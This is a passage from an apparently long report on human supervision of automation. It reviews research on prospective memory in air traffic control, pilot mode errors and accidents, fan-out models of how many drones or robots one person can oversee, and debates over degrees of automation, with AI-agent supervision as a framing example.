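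Students also did some of their other work less well when they had to remember the exception. They detected 88% of conflicts when they had no postponed handoff to remember, but 82% of conflicts that overlapped with one. The longer the overlap, the more conflicts they missed. Routine handoffs became about 60 milliseconds slower, while accepting new aircraft was not measurably affected. A supervisor who remembers every postponed action may therefore still do other work less well. Loft's review, *Applying Psychological Science to Examine Prospective Memory in Simulated Air Traffic Control*, reports such declines in this research more generally. They are evidence against the view that prospective memory is purely automatic.

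The evidence on delay is mixed. Stone, Dismukes and Remington (2001), in *Prospective Memory in Dynamic Environments*, used a simpler task that resembled air traffic control. People forgot more postponed actions when they had more aircraft to direct, but increasing the delay from one minute to three or five had no effect. People also did worse when they had to repeat speech aloud as they heard it, which Stone and colleagues interpreted as evidence that repeating speech prevented rehearsal.

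Wilson and colleagues offered a possible reason why the two studies differed on the effect of delay. People in the 2001 study had several postponed actions to remember at once, so each new instruction could have reminded them of the others. If so, the 2001 result may not apply to someone like the developer, whose paused backup is the only postponed action of its kind. The longest delay in either study was five minutes, but a data copy can take hours.

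The 2019 experiment is also a reason to be careful with self-reports. In a questionnaire afterwards, 70% of the students named the postponed handoff as the task the interruption made most difficult, but the interruption had no measurable effect on their handoff performance. Developers who rate a supervision activity as demanding may also be wrong about where they lose track.

People sometimes neglect a task they haven't forgotten. Researchers use the term "cognitive lock-up" for the tendency to dwell on a first fault and neglect later ones. Suppose the developer spends an hour repairing the library upgrade while the search agent waits. The developer may have forgotten the search agent's question, or may have remembered it and kept putting it off because the repair seemed nearly finished. An observer couldn't tell which, but a reminder would help only if the developer had forgotten. In the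 2018 experiments, an analysis of how long students took to return to the conflict suggested that most of those who never returned had forgotten it.

### From students to working supervisors

The main advantage of these experiments is that they can separate forgetting from boredom, ignorance and excessive trust, which are hard to tell apart in real work. In the UNRAVEL task, people knew the order and had to respond every few seconds, and no machine did the work for them. When they made more errors in the order after an interruption but their other choices were just as accurate, by far the most plausible explanation was that they had lost their place.

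The error rates are less useful outside the laboratory. Altmann and colleagues told anyone who scored above 90% in a block to work faster, so the rates depend partly on the pace the experimenters demanded. In the air traffic simulator, participants lost ten points for a missed handoff and forty for an unresolved conflict. A real controller has far stronger reasons to slow down, double-check or make a note.

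The researchers also left out some of the people who did worst. Altmann and colleagues replaced nine participants for low accuracy, and Wilson and colleagues excluded four who performed the postponed handoff correctly on fewer than 10% of trials. This is reasonable when comparing conditions, since those people may not have understood the task, but it makes people look more reliable than they would in a random sample.

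Postponed actions were also more predictable than they usually are at work. In the 2019 experiment, every trial included one, and about one handoff in thirteen was an exception, so students knew they would have to remember something. A supervisor may go weeks without having to pause a backup, and has less reason to watch for the moment to restart it.

Sequence-error rates also varied between participants, from zero to 18% among the 200 students who copied four characters in the UNRAVEL experiments. *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions* cites several studies in which people with lower working memory capacity made more errors after interruptions and took longer to respond. An average error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how often a particular supervisor will lose track.

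Most of these designs interrupt one main task, and few studies have examined interruptions while people handle several tasks at once, according to *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers*. The air traffic simulator comes closest to supervising several machines, because the aircraft keep moving while the student looks elsewhere. But the aircraft follow fixed paths, and they do not stop to ask questions or falsely report that they have finished.

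There is less evidence on practice, and it comes mainly from people with hours of experience rather than years. Knowing a sequence well does not prevent errors, since every student could spell UNRAVEL and many still lost their place. In Venturino's experiment, people followed two values in the first session and returned two days later to follow four and six. Despite the extra practice, they remembered a smaller proportion correctly. The practice did not cancel the effect of the heavier load, though it may have reduced it.

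Wilson told Dolan (2018), in *Study shows how interruptions could screw up the prospective memory*, that he expected experienced controllers to be far less likely than the students to forget postponed actions. He had not measured this, but he hoped to repeat the work with real controllers.

The memory theories suggest that practice will help with some parts of the record more than others. With practice, each step of a daily procedure can become a cue for the next. A supervisor can also learn where on the screen to look for a drone's battery level, but not which of six drones will have a 60% battery on a given afternoon, because that changes every day.

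## Studies of pilots tracking automation that changes its own state

Unlike the people in the fire-engine experiment, a supervisor of automation often has to discover that something has changed. Researchers have studied this most closely in airliners. A mode is a machine setting that determines what the machine does and how it responds to input. A typical airliner has about 25 modes, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), and some change without a command from the pilot at that moment.

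Losing track of a mode can cause trouble even with a simple device. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, give the example of a remote control that operates a television, video recorder, cable box or stereo, depending on which of four buttons the user pressed last. Someone presses "VCR", starts a film and then gets a phone call. They press "mute" and nothing happens, because the remote is still in video mode and mute is a television command. The buttons don't stay down and there is no indicator light, so the user can only know the mode by remembering which button they pressed last.

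A mode error occurs when a person takes an action that would be right in one mode while the device is in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in the second edition of *Behind Human Error*, points out that this requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that interprets the same input differently in different modes. The psychologist Donald Norman had classified mode errors as slips, in which a person means to do one thing and does another. Woods and colleagues considered this only partly right, because someone using a TV remote, for example, may press the button they meant to press but be mistaken about the remote's state.

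### What changes when the machine works alone

A remote control does nothing until someone presses a button, so its user has to act to make a mistake and usually notices it at once. Woods and colleagues argued that users of advanced automation can make a mistake by doing nothing, and may not notice it right away. An airliner's flight management system, the computer that holds the planned route and can steer the aircraft along it, can fly from shortly after takeoff through landing without another command. A wrong setting may therefore have no visible effect for a long time. Olson (2000), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, notes that a navigation entry made before the aircraft leaves the gate may not affect the flight until many hours later.

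The automation can also change mode without a direct command from the pilot at that moment, which is called an indirect mode change. If the new mode is unsuitable, the pilot can make an error by failing to intervene. Olson wrote that as automation took over direct control of aircraft, incorrect control actions became less common and failures to intervene became more common.

Something similar could happen to the developer with three AI agents. Suppose the search agent asks whether José and Jose count as one name, and the developer leaves to find out. Meanwhile, the agent finds the answer in the shop's documentation and asks whether it may delete the test accounts. The developer returns and types "yes", which is the right answer to the first question, but the agent treats it as permission to delete the accounts.

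### Three kinds of mode change

Mode awareness includes anticipating the next mode change, so what a pilot must remember depends on what can trigger a change. The examples below are from the Boeing 737-300.

| Trigger | Example | What the pilot must keep in mind |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot's input | The pilot selects vertical speed mode and enters a rate of climb | Which mode is active, and whether it is working towards the latest target |
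| A preset target | The aircraft reaches the chosen altitude, levels off and goes into altitude hold | The target, and the need to select a climb mode again before climbing further |
| A protective override | The rate of climb is too high for the aircraft to keep a safe speed, so the automation leaves vertical speed mode for level change mode, which gives priority to speed | The limit, and how close the aircraft is to it |

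The memory theories suggest that these three kinds of mode change should differ in how hard they are to track. A pilot who selects a mode has had it in mind at least once. A pilot can foresee the change that occurs when the aircraft reaches a preset target, but may have entered that target long before. An override has no scheduled time, and it depends on conditions, such as speed, that the pilot may not be watching for that purpose.

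Some changes do not fit neatly into one row. The same button can activate different modes depending on the aircraft's state when the pilot presses it. One pilot can also change a mode without the other's agreement, so each has to keep track of both pilots' commands.

### What pilots reported and what they did

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied 737-300 pilots in three ways. They first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. Of these, 45% agreed that the flight management system still had modes and features they did not understand. The pilots also described particular surprises, including 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded, most often the protective override in the table, and 10 reports of difficulty keeping track of which target values were active.

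One report shows how late the consequences of an omission can appear. Air traffic control had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew did not update the cruise altitude in the computer. At the planned descent point, the aircraft stayed level and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. By the time the crew found the cause, the aircraft had passed the descent point, and the automation then flew it down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path.

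Only 15% of the pilots answered the survey, and those with a surprise to report may have been more likely to do so. The survey is therefore good evidence that these problems occur, but not of how often they occur. Sarter and Woods found many of the same problems when they watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft, and unexpected mode changes were again among the most frequent.

They then designed a simulator flight to provoke the problems. Twenty volunteers each flew for an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor acting as the other pilot. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 for the airline and averaged 1,011 hours in highly automated cockpits. The other six had nearly finished their training on it. An observer recorded what the volunteers did and asked them questions during quiet periods.

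| What the pilot had to know or do | Pilots who succeeded, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots, including disconnecting the automatic throttle | 4 |
| Predict the two main mode labels that appear during takeoff | 5 |
| Give the altitude at which go-around mode, used to abandon a landing, becomes available | 5 |
| Predict what happens if the rate of climb is too high in vertical speed mode | 9 |
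| Name all three ways to leave approach mode once the aircraft is following the radio beams to the runway | 3 |
| Activate a suitable mode every time after entering a new target | 13 |

On the takeoff question, 16 of the 20 pilots left out the step of disconnecting the automatic throttle. Up to 64 knots, the throttle pushes the levers towards takeoff power, so they will move forward again if a pilot only pulls them back. But the pilots were describing the procedure, not carrying it out, and two said they would hold the levers back by hand just in case. Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who did not understand the throttle would think of this in time, though a pilot with a hand on the levers would probably feel them move.

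The last row of the table records the pilots' actions rather than their statements. Seven pilots entered a new altitude or route at least once without activating a mode that would fly to it. Five of the six trainees did this, as did two of the fourteen experienced pilots.

The pilots also had trouble noticing when indications disappeared. At about 3,000 feet on the final descent, the experimenters switched off the glideslope, a radio beam that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Its indicator and the steering bars vanished from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at that display. Sarter and Woods did not measure the delays precisely, but the observation agrees with the idea that absence is a poor cue.

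The percentages are rough because the study had only 20 pilots. If 4 out of 20 succeed, the true rate among similar pilots could plausibly be from 6% to 44%. The flight was also designed to include situations that pilots rarely meet, and fewer than six of the 20 had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. The results therefore show where pilots' understanding of the automation was weak, but they don't measure how often pilots would lose track on an ordinary flight.

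Still, the pilots did worse than one would expect from the survey answers. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." If this is common, surveys will underestimate the problem, because people can't report gaps in their knowledge that they haven't noticed.

In a later study, *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) used a simulator to reproduce a complete flight on the Airbus A320, one of the most automated airliners of its time. They found that mode errors and surprises still occurred. There seemed to be more situations in which pilots could intervene late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. They suggested that this might be because the automation was more independent and its parts affected one another more.

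### Where pilots look

In these studies, researchers mostly inferred what pilots had noticed from their answers and actions. A team from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois added a more direct measure by recording eye movements. In their study, described in *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), ten captains and ten first officers who flew only the Boeing 747-400 made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The experimenters artificially changed a mode label on the display three times to see whether the pilot would notice.

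The pilots looked at basic information such as speed and altitude far more than at the indications of what the automation was doing. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when the mode changed automatically. Sometimes they looked at a label but did not take in what it meant for the aircraft. In Boeing research reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, pilots did not detect 30–40% of mode changes even though the display highlighted them.

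Pilots can know the mode without looking at its label. Another eye-tracking experiment found that crews relied little on the labels and used various other strategies to keep track of the mode. For example, a pilot might expect the aircraft to level off at 10,000 feet and confirm it from the altitude. If an artificial change affected only the label, a pilot who judged the mode from the aircraft's behaviour would have had nothing to notice. A pilot who missed such a change had not read the label, but might still have noticed a real change.

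Most of this research also tests one pilot at a time. In *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, Jarvis (2017) noted that very little of it had examined the second pilot, whose role is to monitor, so Jarvis collected eye-tracking data from 17 Boeing 737 crews. Accident reports had often called pilots' monitoring "inadequate" or "ineffective", usually without data on where the pilots had looked.

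### Bangalore and Strasbourg

An aircraft can hold its speed by varying engine thrust or by raising and lowering its nose. In 1990, an Airbus A320 approached Bangalore in a mode called open descent, which leaves the engines at idle and controls speed with the nose. The appropriate mode for that part of the flight would have used thrust. With its engines idling, the aircraft could not hold both the selected speed and the correct path, and the steering bars on the display directed the pilot well below that path. According to Woods and colleagues, the crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

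Open descent could activate in at least five ways, three of which did not involve selecting it. The aircraft appears to have entered the mode because the pilot chose a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target. The same choice would not have triggered open descent in this way if the aircraft had been further away. To know the mode, the pilot therefore had to know this rule and notice how close the aircraft was to the old target, as well as remember every command.

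The evidence about which mode was active is stronger than the evidence about what the pilot knew. In 1993, Sarter and Woods wrote that the pilot "must not have been aware" of being within 200 feet. A year later, Woods and colleagues wrote only that the pilot "may not have been aware" of it. Both accounts cite a 1990 news report about the investigation. The pilot's lack of awareness is a plausible explanation, but it is an inference.

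In January 1992, another A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. The crew had entered "33" for the descent, which means an angle of 3.3 degrees in one mode and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute in another. At a ground speed of 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is about 880 feet per minute, so the other mode would make the aircraft descend nearly four times as fast. Pilots entered both values in the same display window and had to look at a separate label to see which mode was active.

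Woods and colleagues, citing the preliminary report of the French commission of inquiry, were cautious about this accident too. They wrote that the crew "apparently" believed the automation was in the angle mode, and that a mode error "seems to have been an important factor" among various others. The crew had less than a minute to detect the mistake. Later accounts can be less cautious. Olson presented the mode error as fact, and gave the intended angle as 3.0 degrees, which does not fit an entry of 33.

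Earlier incidents make the explanation more credible. After the crash, Captain C. Seaman, the head of safety at British Airways, described a flight on which A320 pilots had confused the same two modes, were warned that they were too close to the ground and abandoned the landing. Another airline had recorded two similar incidents. These cases cannot establish what the Strasbourg crew believed, but they show that trained pilots could confuse the modes.

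### Finding states that look the same

Designers can find some of these problems before an accident happens. Andre and Degani showed this with a car's cruise control, after an incident in which Degani was the driver. One rainy night, Degani set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for about ten miles, and by then he had forgotten that the cruise control was on. He took an exit and lifted his foot to let the car slow down. Just below 40, the cruise control took over again and the car sped into an empty intersection.

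Andre and Degani described the system as five levels:

| Level | Cruise control | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Controls the speed |
| 2 | On, with no speed set | Controls the speed |
| 3 | On, with a speed stored, after the driver has braked | Controls the speed |
| 4 | On and engaged, with a speed set | Overrides it with the gas pedal |
| 5 | On, engaged and holding the set speed | Does nothing |

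Degani was driving at 60 miles per hour, which put him at level 4. The controls looked the same as at level 2, and no indicator showed that the cruise control was engaged. If a driver lifts their foot at level 2, the car slows steadily, but at level 4 it slows to 40 and then holds that speed. The driver can't tell from the display which will happen.

The argument can be written as a general test. Let d(s) be everything the user can see of the machine's settings in state s, and let r(s, a) be what happens after action a in that state. The display hides a difference between states s and t if

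d(s) = d(t), but r(s, a) ≠ r(t, a) for some action a.

For the car, s is level 2, t is level 4 and a is lifting the foot off the gas. If level 3 looks the same as level 2, the test should also reveal a hidden difference between them, because pressing "resume" at level 3 returns the car to the stored speed, while at level 2 no speed is stored.

To apply the test, a designer lists the states, groups those that look alike and compares the effect of each action within a group. Five states make only ten pairs, but 25 modes would make 300 even if an aircraft could be in only one mode at a time. In practice several modes are active together, which makes even more combinations, so a computer would have to do the comparison.

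Andre and Degani assumed that the user remembers nothing about earlier states, because they thought a display should make such memory unnecessary. Under that assumption, even a driver who understands the system perfectly cannot predict what the car will do. Better training in how the system works would not solve the problem, although it might persuade drivers to try harder to remember.

The test shows that an error is possible but does not measure how likely it is. Degani analysed a fault he already knew from experience, so the example does not show how well the method finds unknown ones. A design can also pass the test and still cause mode errors. The Strasbourg display distinguished the two modes with a label, but a pilot who did not read the label could still confuse them.

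### Memory, training or the display

Degani's incident is the clearest case of forgetting. He knew that he had set the cruise control, but he lost track of it over ten miles and had nothing to remind him. This was a failure of bookkeeping, because an accurate, up-to-date record would have prevented it. A light showing that the cruise control was engaged would have provided that record, so the display was as much at fault as his memory.

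In the abandoned takeoff, by contrast, 13 of the 20 pilots did not understand how the automatic throttle worked during takeoff, and three others understood it but did not use that knowledge until the experimenter prompted them. Most of these pilots had not forgotten the current mode but did not know what it implied, so a correct label would not have helped them. Several of the most dramatic results in the simulator study therefore reflect gaps in knowledge rather than failures to keep track of the mode.

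Even the seven pilots who did not activate a mode are hard to classify. Sarter and Woods say in one paper that these pilots forgot, perhaps because the buttons were some distance from the keypad. In another, they suggest the pilots thought entering a target was enough, as it would be with a human colleague. The large difference between trainees and experienced pilots could support either explanation, since practice both corrects misunderstandings and makes the next step easier to remember.

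Experience may also teach pilots to reduce what they have to track. When air traffic control asked for an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, 11 of the 14 experienced pilots changed the program they were already using, while five of the six trainees switched to another mode. The 11 explained that switching modes and then switching back would make it harder to keep track of modes and targets. But experience made a major difference on only a few of the tasks, and many experienced pilots still had gaps in their knowledge.

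Training and display problems are also hard to separate because pilots learn partly from what they see the automation do. If a mode change is easy to miss, a pilot may never discover that they have misunderstood it. Pilots can also get by with a few familiar modes, which hides gaps in their knowledge until something unusual happens.

Woods and colleagues put most of the responsibility on designers, who add modes without giving people an easy way to follow them. Seaman took a similar view. British Airways training captains had already devised lessons to prevent the confusion between angle and rate of descent, which he described as using human adaptability to make up for a shortfall in the system.

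Pilots had the mode labels in front of them, but Woods and colleagues argue that pilots must decide to check a small label while other tasks compete for their attention. The eye-tracking results support this argument. But the theory would be impossible to refute if every missed label counted as proof of a bad display. Highlighting a change is a reasonable attempt to make it noticeable, and pilots still missed about a third of the highlighted changes.

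On balance, the pilot studies provide better evidence that pilots lose track of the mode because of inconspicuous displays and incomplete knowledge than because of forgetting. None of them showed, with the display and the pilot's knowledge of the automation held constant, that a pilot knew the current mode and then forgot it. Memory still matters because pilots have to remember or work out whatever the display does not make clear. To measure how much each cause contributes, researchers would need to change the display without changing the pilots' training or workload.

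## Models and simulator tests of how many machines one person can supervise

Unlike the airline pilots, who each had only one aircraft to follow, a person supervising several machines also has to divide their time among them. Robotics researchers have tried to calculate how many machines one person can supervise, using two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can work acceptably without human attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person must attend to the machine before leaving it alone again.

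Suppose a delivery drone can fly for 10 minutes between instructions, and giving it new ones takes 2 minutes. Each 12-minute cycle needs 2 minutes of the person's time, so one person has time for 12/2 = 6 drones. This number is the fan-out (FO):

FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

While the person attends to one drone, the other five fly unattended. Handling those five takes 10 minutes, so the person returns to the first drone exactly when it needs attention.

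Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* derives the formula from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, here one sixth. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* counts only the machines doing useful work, so the "+ 1" depends on whether the machine receiving attention counts as working. It does for a car, which keeps moving while its driver steers, but not for a factory robot that stands still while someone sets it up. If the drones hover without making progress during the 2 minutes of instruction, six of them still fill the person's time, but only five are making progress at any moment.

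### What the two times leave out

Olsen and Goodrich drew a curve showing how a robot's effectiveness falls the longer it goes without attention. Its neglect time is how long it takes to fall to the minimum acceptable level, so a stricter minimum or a harder task shortens the neglect time. Slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but usually makes it less useful.

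The supervisor also affects the figure. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by giving a simulated robot a random starting point and goal, and timing how long it ran before it got stuck or arrived. These times were much longer than those implied by how people actually used the robots. Videotapes showed that people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and gave robots short, safe goals because they did not trust them with long ones.

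Olsen and Wood therefore switched to timing how long a robot kept making progress after each command, until it stopped or received another. Earlier participants, who were paid a fixed amount, had often made little effort, so the researchers held races with prizes. Groups of eight people competed by steering simulated robots through mazes to find ten targets. Each racer had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured the average number moving.

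| Robot's response to an obstacle | Robots kept moving, 35% obstacles | Robots kept moving, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off and tries again | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a way round, as far as it can sense | 5.11 | 9.09 |

All three robots had the same controls, so if the formula is right, each should need about the same interaction time. Interaction time includes thinking, which Olsen and Wood could not observe directly, so they estimated it by dividing each robot's average running time by the fan-out. In the denser maze they got 3.06, 2.77 and 2.88, with no statistically reliable difference among the three robots.

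In another test, Olsen and Wood made the bouncing robots five times faster. People kept 1.62 of them moving instead of 4.44, and the estimated effort per interaction fell from 3.51 to 2.53. Olsen and Wood attributed this fall to the reduced need to monitor the robots and switch between them. If they are right, interaction time grows with the number of machines, and using an interaction time measured with one machine will overestimate the fan-out. For example, if the drones' interaction time rises from 2 to 3 minutes once several are in the air, the fan-out drops from 6 to 10/3 + 1 = 4.3.

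Keeping track of each robot is part of this growing burden. Olsen and Wood divided interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, getting reacquainted with its goals and problems, deciding what to do, and giving the command. The person does the first two mostly from memory unless the display helps. Olsen and Goodrich also wrote that memory limits fan-out, because the person must remember each robot's state, its interface mode and what it can do.

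The time a person needs to resume supervising a machine also varies. Scott, Mercier and colleagues, in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, had nine students supervise four simulated drones and called them away six times for about two minutes. Their recovery time depended on how complex a decision they faced when they returned. In the complex cases, the best choice depended on what had happened while they were away, such as which way a threat had been moving.

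### Adding the time machines spend waiting

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that the original formula describes a perfect supervisor who never keeps a machine waiting. They identified three reasons a drone waits: the person is working out its problem, is busy with another drone, or has not realised that it needs anything.

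The wait during an interaction is already part of interaction time, so Cummings and Mitchell added only the other two:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Wait time (WT) is the time a drone spends in a queue plus the time its need for attention goes unnoticed. With 2 minutes of waiting per cycle, the fan-out is 10/(2 + 2) + 1 = 3.5, so the person can supervise three drones instead of six.

This formula counts the time a machine spends waiting as time taken from the supervisor. That is reasonable when the supervisor is idle and hasn't noticed a problem. But when a machine waits in a queue, the supervisor is busy helping another machine, so the formula counts the same minutes twice. It therefore probably underestimates how many machines one person can supervise when most of the waiting happens in queues. Cummings and Mitchell offered it as a more cautious upper limit, not as an exact prediction.

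### Why averages mislead

If each drone can fly unattended for 10 minutes (its neglect time) and then needs two minutes of attention (its interaction time), one supervisor can handle six drones without making any of them wait, but only if they need attention exactly two minutes apart. If all six need attention at once, the first gets it immediately, the last waits 10 minutes, and the average wait is five minutes, although the neglect and interaction times have not changed.

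A shared cause can easily make many machines need help at once. Bad weather can affect every drone in an area, and a power cut that puts out traffic lights can cause many robotaxis to send help requests at the same time.

Waiting also builds up when the machines are independent. The table below shows results from a standard queueing model of the same drones. The model assumes that the person helps one drone at a time, and that flight and interaction times follow exponential distributions with averages of 10 and 2 minutes.

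| Drones | Average wait per request | Share of the person's time in use | Drones flying unattended, on average | Fan-out if WT is this wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 minutes | 47% | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 1.3 minutes | 60% | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 minutes | 72% | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 2.8 minutes | 81% | 4.0 | 3.1 |

With six drones, the person is free about a fifth of the time, yet requests wait almost three minutes on average because the person cannot use idle time to handle requests that have not yet arrived.

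In the last column, the revised formula's estimate of capacity falls from 4.6 to 3.1 as the number of drones rises, even though the person and the drones themselves are the same in every row. A designer therefore can't safely use waiting time measured with one number of machines to predict capacity with another.

Crandall (2009) called neglect time and interaction time valuable but "not rich enough". Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, pointed out that fan-out assumes an operator who switches between robots in sequence and never faces a false alarm. A false alarm takes up interaction time without extending any machine's useful work.

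Fan-out calculated from average demand can be a poor guide to staffing a reactor control room. NuScale, a US company that designs small reactors, intends one control-room crew to run several reactor modules. Suppose each module needs 10 minutes of attention every eight hours. One operator's fan-out would be 480/10 + 1 = 49. But if a grid fault disturbs six modules at once and each needs 10 minutes, a lone operator reaches the last one after 50 minutes. Three operators who can each handle a module would reach it after 10. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a staffing test should include trouble in several modules at once, and should check whether the crew acts on the right module as well as how busy it is.

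### Tests with drones and missiles

Cummings and Mitchell tested their waiting-time model with 12 people who each supervised four simulated military drones. The drones flew planned routes to targets. The supervisors had to change the plans when something unexpected happened, answer questions from a commander, and, in most versions of the task, tell each drone when to arm and fire.

Each group of three people used a different display. The first showed the schedule as a table of text, and the second as a coloured timeline. The third added warnings of busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them. With the fourth, the computer armed and fired by itself unless the person objected within 30 seconds. Everyone did one session with seven events that required replanning and one with 13.

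| Why a drone was waiting | How the researchers recognised it | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| The person was dealing with its problem | From selecting the drone to sending a solution | 81.5 seconds |
| The person was busy with another drone | The person moved straight to it after finishing the other task | 35.0 seconds |
| The person had not noticed the need | A drone needed attention and the person was doing nothing | 263.7 seconds |

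Operators' failure to notice that a machine needed attention accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the harder session into their formula, the estimated capacity fell by 36% with the display that fired automatically and by up to 67% with the others.

The result suggests that a supervisor can lose track of machines before running out of time to attend to them. The objection about counting queues twice matters less here because queues made up the smallest part of the waiting. But the researchers always used four drones and calculated the fall in capacity from the waits they measured. They did not test whether people could supervise three drones or would fail with five.

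The category of unnoticed needs also combines several problems. Cummings and Mitchell gave the example of people who left a drone circling because they forgot to arm and fire. Other people let a drone fly into a threat area, perhaps because they had not looked at it or had not understood what they saw. Someone who noticed a problem but sat still while thinking about it would also count as not having noticed it, but someone who overlooked one drone while busy with another would not, so the measure could be too high or too low.

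Unlike the pilot studies, this experiment changed the display while keeping the task the same. Overall, the display made no statistically reliable difference to the time lost because people didn't notice that a drone needed attention, but with three people per display only a very large effect would have shown up. In the harder session, people whose display gave recommendations, which were meant to prevent overload, lost significantly more time this way than people whose computer fired automatically. They had become absorbed in improving the schedule and spent their free moments following the computer's suggestions instead of checking the drones.

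The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, to fit a strike that normally lasts hours into 30 minutes. This made the supervisor busier than in a real mission, but shortened how long they had to remember a postponed action. The experiment therefore gives little information about forgetting over several hours.

Researchers have varied the number of machines more directly in tests of missile retargeting. The US Navy developed a version of its Tomahawk missile that could receive a new target in flight. Cummings describes a two-screen simulator in which a controller follows the missiles and redirects them as the battle changes. In one test using a similar simulation, 42 Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles while also doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and knew less about the situation.

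That test also supported a rule of thumb that performance declines when people are busy more than 70% of the time. In the drone example, each drone takes up one sixth of the supervisor's time, so the rule allows four drones (0.7 × 6 = 4.2), while the original formula allows six. The rule leaves some time for surprises, but it doesn't account for whether the supervisor is busy with the right machine.

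The missile results do not give a fixed limit either. In *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, Jones and Guerlain (2004) tested 42 university students on the same three numbers of missiles, with and without a decision aid. The aid helped, but the experiment did not confirm earlier estimates of how the number of missiles affects performance.

How many machines a person seems able to supervise also depends on which measure researchers use. In a US Air Force simulator, Carretta, Warfield and Patzek compared people controlling 4, 8 or 16 search munitions, small aircraft that look for targets and attack them. The number of munitions had no effect on how many targets people hit, but people with more munitions acquired targets less efficiently.

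These differences probably help explain why the limits found in the earlier simulations cited by Cummings and Mitchell ranged from one to 12 aircraft and from one to eight ground vehicles. Each limit applies to a particular combination of machine, task, display and standard of performance.

### Whether more automation makes supervision easier

Automating more of the work can raise fan-out because each machine then needs less attention. But people may also know less about what the machines are doing and cope worse when something fails. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls harder.

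In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. It ranked the versions in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated how closely each outcome followed that order. A value of +1 means that the outcome rose at every step towards more automation, and −1 that it fell at every step.

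| Outcome | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance of the main task while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Workload | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Performance of the main task after the automation failed | −0.34 |

These figures measure how consistently the outcomes changed, not how much. Routine performance improved most consistently. The fall in situation awareness was just statistically significant, while the reduction in workload fell just short of significance. Only nine experiments measured how well people took over the main task after a failure, and their results ranged from −1 to +0.33. The average is evidence of a real trade-off, but a designer could not use it to predict the effect in a particular control room.

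The harm seemed most likely when automation went from helping people interpret information to choosing or recommending actions. This fits the trouble drone supervisors had with recommendations. It is less clear why supervisors did better when the computer went further and acted by itself, though they may have benefited from having fewer suggestions to think about.

Most of the 18 experiments did not involve professionals doing complex work. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) therefore tested the idea with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. The operators used a computerised procedure system to test the plant's pressure relief system, with no automation or one of three degrees of automation. With more automation, they did not perform significantly worse when a valve failed to close, and their measured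 situation awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested a different kind of failure. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself stops or makes a mistake, but in the experiment the valve failed while the automation still worked and could help the operators. They also noted that each condition had only eight crews and that the study had not measured routine performance. In their own ratings, the operators did report feeling more out of touch with higher automation, as expected.

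Their criticism of the awareness measure is directly relevant to mental bookkeeping. The researchers had asked operators which plant measurements were important at a given moment. An operator can know from general knowledge of the plant that a valve's position matters, but needs an up-to-date record to know whether the valve is open or closed. The improvement in awareness may therefore not mean that operators kept track better.

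Replying to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so experiments on simple tasks may not predict what happens in a power station. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for real workplaces. The evidence from driving is also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, noted that some studies found workload to be about the same with partial automation as with manual driving.

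If automation frees half of a supervisor's time, an employer may give that person twice as many machines. The workload then returns to its old level, but the supervisor has more states to remember and less practice with each machine. An experiment that compares levels of automation while keeping the number of machines fixed, whether at one or several, would not measure these effects.

### Why an AI agent's task length is not its neglect time

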